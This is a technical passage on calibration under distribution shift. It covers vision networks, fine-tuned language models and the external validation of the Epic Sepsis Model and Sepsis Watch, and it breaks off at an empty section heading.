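Most of the models discussed so far are too confident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three networks from 2022 and 2023, are underconfident. It compared them with three older designs: a ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt was more accurate but worse calibrated because its confidence was too low. If it was underconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 76.8%. Temperature scaling sharpened ConvNeXt's probabilities and cut its ECE to 0.016. It also cut the Vision Transformer's ECE to 0.021.

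Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on 95 sets of distorted photographs, made with 19 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The older networks behaved like those in 2019: their ECE rose as the distortion got stronger. The newer networks' ECE fell as accuracy fell. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, 10,000 new photographs that other researchers had collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. The newer networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower there than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

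The newer networks' calibration also stayed fairly stable on ImageNet-A, a much harder set of 7,500 real photographs, while the older networks' calibration became much worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older networks, because ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and one of the three older networks was a ResNet-50.

The falling ECE doesn't show that the newer networks recognised unfamiliar images. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so if a network starts out underconfident, shift brings the two closer together, at least until accuracy drops below confidence. Hekler and colleagues give the same explanation for their results. They also found that confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the older ones, which is better evidence of an improvement.

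### How recalibration can do harm

This also explains why correcting a model on familiar images can make it worse on unfamiliar ones. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern Hekler and colleagues found.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence before correction | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 86% | 77% | 86% |
| Mild shift | 80% | 74% | 83% |
| Severe shift | 60% | 62% | 73% |

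The correction removes a gap of 9 percentage points on familiar images and halves a gap of 6 points under mild shift. Under severe shift, it increases the gap from 2 points to 13. The correction removed the model's original underconfidence, which had been offsetting the effect of the shift.

This was clearest for EVA. At the two strongest levels of distortion, every correction method Hekler and colleagues tried left it worse calibrated than no correction. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth. The methods also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2, where the shift was moderate. They improved ConvNeXt's calibration considerably on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. Even so, the newer networks had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones, including under severe shift.

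Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration depends heavily on which images are used to fit the correction. To the usual calibration images they added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, at a ratio of about one to ten. The target for each texture photograph was an equal probability for every answer. With this addition, temperature scaling gave some of the best calibration under shift, both for models trained from scratch and for fine-tuned foundation models.

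Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input, so it can't lower confidence only on unfamiliar images. The textures can help only by raising the temperature, which makes the model less confident on every image, and the ECE on familiar images often got worse. The textures also often worsened calibration when the researchers averaged three models' predictions. The confidence of an average can't exceed the average confidence of its members, so it may already have been low enough. Averages of fine-tuned foundation models had the best calibration in the study.

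### Whether pretraining caused the underconfidence

Broad pretraining evidently wasn't enough by itself to produce the behaviour of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA under shift. All three were pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, but the older Vision Transformer was also pretrained on a collection of about that size, and its ECE rose under shift like that of the other older networks. Hekler and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of pretraining from those of architecture, data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and regularisation.

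Regularisation is a plausible candidate. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the usual target of 100% for the right answer with a lower one and shares the rest among all the answers:

target = (1 − λ) × original target + λ / K

K is the number of possible answers. With K = 1,000 and λ = 0.05, the target for the right answer is about 95%, so a network that matched its targets exactly would be 95% confident even if it never made a mistake.

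Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions. Without any later correction, this gave models trained from scratch the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two tasks with unfamiliar kinds in familiar categories, it halved the ECE compared with ordinary training. But it often worsened calibration on familiar images. A training method can therefore produce much the same pattern as in Hekler and colleagues' newer networks without any pretraining, though this doesn't show that the training method caused the pattern in those networks.

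### Medical images

The results on ImageNet carried over poorly to medical images. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was much worse calibrated than the Vision Transformer (ViT) before correction. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of their architectures on breast ultrasound scans, photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays, in datasets of 780 to 109,309 images. The type of design mattered more than its age: on all four datasets, ResNet and ConvNeXt, which are convolutional networks (they build up an image from small local patterns), were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, ViT and BEiT.

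The unusual behaviour under shift also disappeared. When the researchers distorted the skin photographs, every network's ECE rose along with its error rate, including ConvNeXt's and BEiT's. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy of the four, and BEiT's calibration deteriorated least. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness they had seen on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, and not from the architectures. This fits Mohta and Raffel's finding that pretraining helps less when it differs from the task. However, fine-tuning on skin photographs changed the number of images, the number of categories and the training procedure as well as the subject matter, so other explanations remain possible.

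Roschewitz and colleagues seem more optimistic about medicine, since their foundation models were better calibrated under shift on medical tasks too. They compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch, whereas all of Hekler and colleagues' medical models were pretrained. Hekler and colleagues' results therefore show that pretraining didn't stop calibration from getting worse under shift, but they can't show how much worse it would have been without pretraining. Both results could hold for the same hospital, since starting from a foundation model might reduce the error in a model's probabilities and still leave them much less trustworthy on a new scanner.

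The benefit of better pretraining also depends on how hard the task is. On tissue samples from an unfamiliar hospital, all of Naganuma and colleagues' models were more than 90% accurate and had an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero, which left little room for improvement.

### Breadth or quantity

None of these results shows whether pretraining helps because the data is broad or because there is a lot of it. Naganuma and colleagues' larger pretraining collections had both more images and a wider range of inputs than their smallest one. The smallest had 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, and the larger ones had 12 to 14 million images in 12,000 to 22,000 categories.

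In 2023, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues varied properties of the pretraining data separately in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They fine-tuned each network on 129,000 wildlife photographs and tested it on photographs from familiar and unfamiliar camera locations. They measured performance with an F1 score that gives rare species as much weight as common ones. A network that does better at familiar locations usually does better at unfamiliar ones too, so the researchers measured *effective robustness*, which is how much better or worse a network does at unfamiliar locations than its score at familiar ones would predict.

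| Change to the pretraining data | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|
| Fewer images | Lower; 25,000 still helped, but 5,000 gave about the same result as no pretraining |
| 1,000 categories merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| 1,000 categories merged into 5 | Much lower, but still better than no pretraining |
| Four times as many categories, with a quarter as many images of each | No difference |
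| A third as many kinds within each category, with the same number of images | No difference |
| Only objects instead of only animals | About the same |
| Photographs of plants and animals by naturalists instead of ImageNet | About the same |
| Computer-generated fractal patterns instead of photographs | Much lower, but still better than no pretraining |

The quantity of pretraining data had the largest effect, and most kinds of variety had little or none. Networks pretrained only on objects such as furniture and tools were about as robust to new camera locations as networks pretrained only on animals, even though the task was to identify animals.

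Su and colleagues found that more kinds per category made their network more accurate on unfamiliar kinds, even without more pictures. This seems to conflict with Ramanujan and colleagues' results, but Su and colleagues varied the data that taught the network its task, while Ramanujan and colleagues varied only the pretraining data. If a network's training examples for "big cat" show only one kind, they give little indication of what else the label covers. Pretraining may instead teach the network to recognise shapes and textures, which it could learn almost as well from pictures of furniture as from pictures of leopards. Also, even Ramanujan and colleagues' least varied data included four kinds per category, and they note that variety would matter in an extreme case, such as a dataset made of copies of one image.

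Fang and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Data determines distributional robustness*, had attributed CLIP's robustness to its training data. Ramanujan and colleagues cite this as support for their own approach. The two conclusions are compatible because Fang and colleagues asked whether the data matter more than the architecture and training method, while Ramanujan and colleagues asked which properties of the data matter. Data could be the main cause of robustness even if swapping one large collection of photographs for another made little difference.

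Ramanujan and colleagues' own experiments show that the source of pretraining images can matter a great deal when the images are different enough. Pretraining on fractals gave less robustness than pretraining on natural-looking images, even with ten times as many fractals. Generated images worked as well as real photographs at 150,000 images and slightly less well at a million. The researchers suggest that once pretraining data are varied enough, further variety adds little.

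Fine-tuning could also hide differences between pretraining collections. Without fine-tuning, CLIP classifies pictures using only what it learned from its pretraining data, but in the wildlife experiments every network also learned from the same 129,000 photographs. After this fine-tuning, versions of CLIP pretrained on 15 million to 400 million images had about the same effective robustness as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. Adding more pretraining images therefore also seems to stop helping at some point, at least on this task.

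Ramanujan and colleagues measured F1 scores and not calibration, so their results can't show whether breadth or quantity keeps a model's confidence in line with its accuracy. Showing that would require a study to fix the number of pretraining images, vary their breadth and measure calibration under shift, and none of the studies here did all three. Ramanujan and colleagues also mostly replaced one source of pretraining images with another, and didn't test what happens when developers combine several. They chose the wildlife task because earlier work had found a large benefit from pretraining there. On a benchmark of satellite images, pretraining gives no such gain in effective robustness after fine-tuning, and they don't explain why the two tasks differ.

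## Fine-tuning a language model on one domain

Developers pretrain language models on broad collections of text, much as they pretrain image models on broad collections of photographs. To get a medical or legal model, they often fine-tune a general one on questions and answers from that field. These questions cover a small range of inputs, but the general model may already answer many of them correctly. How fine-tuning affects its confidence depends partly on how many. (Fine-tuning can also change a model's conduct in unrelated settings, which is a separate problem.)

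Fine-tuning minimises the same cross-entropy loss as other training, applied to each token of the target answer. If a model already answers a question correctly, training can lower the loss only by raising its confidence, as happens when image networks keep training after they classify every training example correctly. A dataset of such questions contains no evidence that the model is ever wrong. If the right answer instead starts at a probability of 10%, training has to take probability away from wrong answers that the model favoured.

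### Questions the model can already answer

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They sorted training questions using a method from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The method puts each question to the model several times with different examples in the prompt. Roughly, a question is known if the model consistently answers it correctly and unknown if the model never answers it correctly.

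Wang and colleagues then made six equal-sized training sets from OpenBookQA, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. The sets ranged from entirely unknown questions to entirely known ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on each set, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the share of known questions. Calibration worsened even when only a fifth of the questions were known. The same pattern appeared on two other collections of questions that the model had not trained on. Accuracy followed no regular pattern.

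Test accuracy for the model trained on known questions stopped improving after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together for the model trained on unknown questions. The model trained on known questions ended up with average confidence above 85% on both its right and wrong answers. At step 600, it gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 77% of the time (an AUROC of 0.77), compared with 85% for the model trained on unknown questions. Training on known questions therefore inflated confidence and also made it less useful for deciding which answers to check.

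Wang and colleagues found the same effect on calibration in three other models of 7 to 13 billion weights, with mathematical and medical questions, and when they updated all the weights instead of a small added set. They did not test larger models.

Deleting known questions might seem the obvious cure, but it didn't work reliably. Removing 25% of them improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on OpenBookQA. Deletion also makes the dataset smaller, which the six equal-sized sets had avoided. What worked better was to keep every question and penalise high confidence only on the known ones. With one such penalty, the ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 11.2% to 2.5% and accuracy rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.6%, while temperature scaling lowered the ECE only to 9.9%. The selective penalty also beat the same penalty applied to a random selection of the same number of questions, which is better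 evidence that the known questions were responsible. (Bayesian adapters, which treat the fine-tuned weights as uncertain, are another approach.)

### New facts and forgotten ones

Gekhman and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on unknown facts can make a model more likely to hallucinate, or state something false as fact, whereas the results above make unknown material look safer. They fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions from memory and varied how many of the facts were new to it. When they stopped training after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the new facts made little difference to accuracy on test questions. After 50 passes, the new facts lowered accuracy, and the model had become more likely to hallucinate about things it could previously answer.

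In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tracked this decline during training. They fine-tuned models on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 new ones, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book, and tested them on other facts the models had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 93% in the first pass or two through the data, as the models learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as they learned the new facts. The table gives the final results for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

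| Training facts | Weights updated | New facts answered correctly | Other known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and new | All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new | Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known only | All | – | 95.8% |

Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, let the model learn the format but almost none of the new facts, and it forgot very little. The forgetting therefore came with learning new facts rather than with fine-tuning itself.

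Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations: the model might run out of room for facts, it might learn to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they invented places and gave some of them city-like names and others random strings of characters. Learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but learning even a million facts about places named with random strings did almost no harm. A shortage of room can't explain this difference, and neither can a learned tendency to answer, since both kinds of training data rewarded an answer every time. A specialist dataset may be especially prone to this interference because its new facts are likely to resemble those the model has already learned about the field.

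The interference is avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then continued on the full dataset with an added penalty:

loss = −log(p) + λ × KL(copy, model)

The last term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and λ sets its weight. With this penalty, accuracy on the other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, the penalty reduced the fall from 7.4 points to 1.7.

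### Why the two findings are compatible

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on material it already knows makes it overconfident, while Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new material makes it wrong more often. The first result is about how well confidence matches accuracy, and the second is about accuracy alone. Suppose one fine-tuned model is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 99%, and another is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 81%. The second is better calibrated on average, but it gives four times as many wrong answers.

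The tests also differed. Wang and colleagues tested the model on new questions from the same collection, where accuracy could improve because practice on one science question can help with another. Kaplan and colleagues used isolated facts, where learning one country's capital doesn't help with the next, and checked what the model had lost. Harm from new facts also appears late in training, after the model has learned the format.

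The findings have conflicting implications for a developer, since one is a reason to use less known material and the other is a reason to use less new material. None of these three studies measured both forgetting and calibration in the same model, so they don't show how to trade one off against the other.

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in at least two ways. Wang and colleagues used token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, confidence can be the probability of the letter that the model chooses. A written answer has several tokens, so the result depends on how one combines their probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36, but the geometric mean, which Wang and colleagues used for long answers, is 0.71. The product is the probability of that exact wording, so it can be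 low just because the same answer can be phrased in other ways.

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model generates that number as text, and it needn't match the token probabilities. For example, a model could give the letter B a probability of 99% and then write that it is 70% confident. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain answers without confidence statements, so training on them changes the stated numbers only as a side effect.

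Even when applied to token probabilities, a correction fitted to one kind of answer can fail badly on another. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on medical questions with written answers, then fitted a temperature to held-out medical questions. On OpenBookQA's multiple-choice questions, this temperature raised the ECE from 8.0% to 54.8%. The model answered 65.2% of these questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 34.8 points of that error, and the temperature must have left the model badly underconfident on many questions. Both the subject of the questions and the form of the answers had changed, and the result doesn't show which change contributed more to the error.

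### Calibration after standard fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a model's stated confidence before and after fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B separately on three tasks: facts about 200 invented authors, university-level chemistry, and following instructions in Galician, a language with little text in the pretraining data. They then tested each version on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model chose an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

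| Fine-tuning data | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | −13.9 points | +14.7 points |
| Chemistry | −5.9 points | +1.4 points |
| Galician | −7.8 points | +6.2 points |

A point on the Brier score is 0.01, and a rise is bad. (The Galician figures need some caution, because the paper gives exactly the same ones for a different fine-tuning method, so one set may be a copying error.)

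A model's Brier score can rise because its accuracy falls, even if its stated confidence doesn't change. If the model always stated 90% confidence, a 13.9-point fall in accuracy would raise the score by 11.1 points. Much of the rise after training on the invented authors could therefore come from the model making more mistakes while stating the same confidence. On the same assumption, the chemistry model's Brier score would have risen by 4.7 points. It rose by only 1.4, so the model's stated confidence probably fell somewhat or matched its mistakes better.

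Fine-tuning on the invented authors did the most harm, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding about new facts. This result may also be consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that unknown material was better for calibration, because they compared fine-tuned models with one another, while Prashant and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the original. Unknown material could be less harmful than known material and still leave a model worse calibrated than before fine-tuning. The three tasks also differ in much more than how new their content was.

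Prashant and colleagues' main aim was to reduce forgetting, by changing the learning rate. They proved, under some assumptions about the network, that for small steps the old-task loss can rise in one step by no more than roughly

constant × learning rate × √(training loss)

Each weight update is the learning rate times the gradient of the loss. The gradient depends on the difference between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities, and the square root of the loss limits how large that difference can be. FINCH therefore makes the learning rate proportional to 1/√(training loss). If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold. The learning rate is lowest when the material is most unfamiliar, which is when a large update could overwrite the most prior learning.

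Across two models and three tasks, FINCH removed 93% of the total accuracy loss on four general tests. Calibration recovered much less. After training on the invented authors with FINCH, TruthfulQA accuracy was only 2.6 points below the original model's, but the Brier score was still 9.1 points worse. The drop in accuracy probably explains only two or three of those points, which suggests that fine-tuning also made the model's stated confidence less accurate. On chemistry, FINCH left the Brier score slightly worse than standard fine-tuning did.

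### How much confidence persists from pretraining

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that patterns of confidence from pretraining largely survive fine-tuning. They pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then fine-tuned each model on the same instructions. For each of 20 benchmarks, they checked whether the mixtures that gave the highest average confidence before fine-tuning still did afterwards.

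In models with 240 million weights, differences in confidence between the training mixtures mostly persisted after fine-tuning. The average correlation between confidence before and after was about 0.67. In models with a billion weights it was only about 0.4, although accuracy carried over better in the larger models. The correlation dropped most for commonsense questions, from 0.87 to 0.40. "Largely persists" therefore fairly describes the smaller models but not the larger ones, and both are tiny by current standards. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only nine mixtures. For a single benchmark, a correlation of 0.4 from nine points is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8.

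Calibration can get much worse even if the models' confidence before fine-tuning correlates perfectly with their confidence afterwards. Suppose the nine models' average confidence ranges from 50% to 58% before fine-tuning, and each model's average then rises by 30 points. The correlation is 1, but if accuracy rose by only 10 points, the models would be much more overconfident than before. Fan and colleagues' result concerns which models are more confident than others, so it doesn't contradict the losses of calibration that Prashant and colleagues measured.

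Fan and colleagues also compared confidence with accuracy across benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 on science benchmarks, both before and after fine-tuning, and about −0.1 on commonsense benchmarks. They interpret the negative value as a sign that models are more confident when they are wrong. But they calculated the correlation from averages over whole benchmarks, so it shows only that the commonsense benchmarks with higher confidence didn't have higher accuracy. They also fine-tuned on a broad mixture of instructions, and training on a single domain might disturb confidence more.

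### A medical model and a general one

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares the general model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of it fine-tuned on medical data. In one task, the models read an extract from a health record and chose the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, they decided whether a term in such an extract was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

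| Task | Questions | Random guessing | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Identify jargon | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

The difference in the first task is small enough to be due to chance, and it shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The difference in the second task persisted through every change of wording they tried.

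The medical model was also more overconfident on both tasks, judging by token probabilities. Keng and Sun show this in a graph without giving an ECE, but their error analysis gives some idea of how large the difference is. On the jargon task, the medical model made 368 errors that the general model avoided, and in 367 of them it labelled an ordinary word, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", as jargon. The general model made 197 errors that the medical model avoided, and in 196 of them it missed jargon. The two answers' raw scores differed by an average of 3.04 for the medical model's errors and 1.64 for the general model's, which correspond to confidences of about 95% and 84%.

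Keng and Sun suggest that medical training strengthened an association between clinical text and technical terms. Mostly the same internal components favoured the right answers in both models, but the medical model seemed to give more weight to components that favoured "jargon". Reducing that weight raised the medical model's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%.

The labels for this task make the result harder to interpret. All the terms came from a dataset in which experts had marked words that people with at most a seventh-grade education would find difficult. Keng and Sun then used an automatic filter to relabel a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close to an everyday one in Wiktionary. When the medical model classified such a term as jargon, its answer counted as an error even though it matched the experts' original judgement. Some of its confident errors may therefore be defensible.

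Comparing one pair of models also can't show what medical fine-tuning does in general. UltraMedical differs from the general model in its training procedure as well as its data, and Keng and Sun say they therefore can't isolate the effect of specialisation. They tried to train a controlled version but couldn't make one good enough to use. The result is a reason to test a specialist model before relying on it, but it is weak evidence that specialist models are usually worse.

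### Where specialists do better

Prashant and colleagues tested specialisation more fairly, because they compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on new chemistry questions from 29.2% to 62.5%, and Llama 3 8B's from 38.3% to 55.8%. The questions were multiple-choice, so it was clear which answers were right. Every chemistry accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 1/120, which suggests a test of about 120 questions. That is too few to distinguish methods whose accuracies differ by a few points, but Qwen3-4B's 33-point gain is far too large to be chance.

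Accuracy on questions about the invented authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. The test questions were rewordings of facts from the training data, so the gain shows that the model had memorised those facts, not that it had become better at answering questions about authors in general. Memorising may still be all a company wants from a model trained on its own product manuals.

The amount of data from the field also matters. Bao and colleagues' specialised models beat the general one in biology, which had the most data, but not in chemistry, which had the least.

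Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on chemistry raised its chemistry score but lowered its score by 17.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 17.6 points on a test of following instructions. With FINCH's learning rates, the model reached 65.0% in chemistry, gained 0.6 points on MMLU and lost only 4.4 points on following instructions. A model can therefore specialise without losing most of its general ability, at least at this size.

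Prashant and colleagues measured calibration only on TruthfulQA, so their results don't show how far to trust the chemistry model's confidence about chemistry. Wang and colleagues tested models on the tasks they were trained on, including WinoGrande, in which the model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. With 580 training questions, Llama 3 8B was right 78.0% of the time and had an ECE of 20.5%. With 2,258 questions, it was right 84.5% of the time and had an ECE of 14.8%. If it was never underconfident, its average confidence was about 98.5% with the smaller set and 99.3% with the larger one, so calibration improved because the model was right more often while its confidence stayed close to 100%.

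## Sepsis prediction inside and outside the hospitals that trained it

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had properly tested it. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves a patient's chance of survival. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. It is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Several times an hour, it converts the data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and hospitals can alert staff when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

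Epic developed its sepsis prediction model with more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The training data came from few sources but included many examples, so the exaggeration that small samples cause is unlikely to explain the model's later problems. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

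### What an alert meant in Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, which had supplied none of the training data. The AUROC was 0.63, so the model had lost at least half of its reported advantage over random guessing. Its calibration was also poor. Michigan Medicine set the alert threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The published totals give these results:

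| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The risk of sepsis was 6.6% among all patients, 12.1% among those with an alert, and 5.4% among those without one. Clinicians who examined every patient at the first alert would have seen about eight patients for each one with sepsis, and still missed two-thirds of the cases.

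Many of the patients the model caught were already getting treatment. Only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. The threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Definitions of sepsis

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that published AUROCs for this model range from 0.47 to 0.83. Differences between hospitals' patients may explain part of this range, but the researchers also measured different things.

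Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Otles and colleagues instead used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but billing codes are an imprecise way to identify sepsis. The difference between the two definitions is a concept shift, which would exist even if Michigan's patients were just like those in the model's training data.

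The best evidence on how much the definition of sepsis matters comes from a later version of the model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions to the same patients and scores. The AUROC was 0.85 with the CDC's definition, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, which researchers often use, and 0.94 with a definition derived from Medicare's quality rules. They also cite a study of the first version that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of the range Epic itself reported.

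### Predictions made after the doctor's

The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. To find out how much this helped the model, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues analysed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of them with sepsis, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They took each patient's highest score before a cutoff and varied the cutoff.

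| Scores counted | AUROC | Patients with an alert who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

These results come from one model, one hospital and one definition of sepsis, so differences between hospitals can't explain them. In the last row, patients with an alert were about as likely to have sepsis as patients in general. In 84.8% of cases, clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so the last row covers the period when a warning would have been most useful. The orders played much the same role as chest tubes, which reveal a collapsed lung only after a doctor has found it.

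Reliance on clinicians' orders probably explains only part of the fall in the AUROC of Epic's model from 0.62 to 0.47. Early in a stay, the record contains less information for any model to use. The method may also give patients without sepsis more time to reach a high score, because the whole stay counts for a patient who never has a relevant order, while a patient with sepsis may have only a few hours before the first order. Kamran and colleagues ran the same test on a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The drop for Epic's model was 0.06 larger, which is a rough estimate of how much that model depended on what clinicians already suspected.

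This problem would exist even if Epic had trained the model on every hospital in the country. Doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so antibiotic orders would have predicted sepsis in the added data too.

### Nine hospitals with the same model

A hospital's mix of patients also seems to affect how well the model works. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues tested the first version at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters. AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill.

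Nine hospitals are too few to show which of these features matters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists each hospital's results, and the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8. But two hospitals had far more sepsis than the others, at about 12% of encounters, and their AUROCs were only 0.54 and 0.56. Without those two, the correlation is about −0.2.

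Patel and colleagues combined the external tests of the first version and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Nine of the 11 sites in the calculation are Lyons and colleagues' hospitals. The other two come from the Michigan studies described above, which cover overlapping periods at the same institution and so probably include many of the same patients. Almost all the variation between sites (99.7%) was beyond what chance would produce. The analysis is good evidence that Epic's figure was too optimistic for these hospitals, but the average is a weak guide to what any other hospital should expect.

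Epic's range also came from only three sites. A test on hundreds of thousands of patients can measure a model's performance at those sites precisely but show little about how much performance varies at other sites.

### Why Sepsis Watch transferred

Having few sources is not enough to make a sepsis model fail elsewhere. Duke University developed Sepsis Watch from the records of a single hospital in 2014 and 2015. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports a dataset of 42,000 inpatient encounters, about a tenth of Epic's. Sepsis Watch still did no worse than Epic's model at other hospitals. When Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Ohio, its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

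Unlike the Michigan studies, the Ohio test by Valan and colleagues kept the definition of sepsis that Duke had used for training, so the model was predicting the outcome it had learned to predict. The Ohio test also used only the first 36 hours of each encounter and included everyone who came to the emergency department and stayed at least an hour, even those who soon went home. The Michigan studies covered admitted patients.

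Including people who go home makes a high AUROC easier to achieve, because many of them are plainly less ill than the patients with sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' study, for example, the model's AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. The gap between Epic's model in Michigan (0.63) and Sepsis Watch in Ohio (more than 0.9) is therefore a poor measure of how much better Sepsis Watch is.

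Clinicians' suspicions may also have improved Sepsis Watch's results. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, lists medications among the model's inputs, and a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a blood culture. Valan and colleagues did not repeat the test using only scores from before the first order. If doctors in North Carolina and Ohio respond to suspected sepsis in similar ways, a model could transfer well between them by detecting that response.

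The two models also differ in design, as Sepsis Watch is a neural network that follows a patient's measurements over time. The comparison therefore doesn't show which difference made it transfer. Still, training data from one hospital can be enough for a model to work at others, at least when the definition of sepsis stays the same and the model is used in the early hours of a hospital visit.

### Training the second version locally

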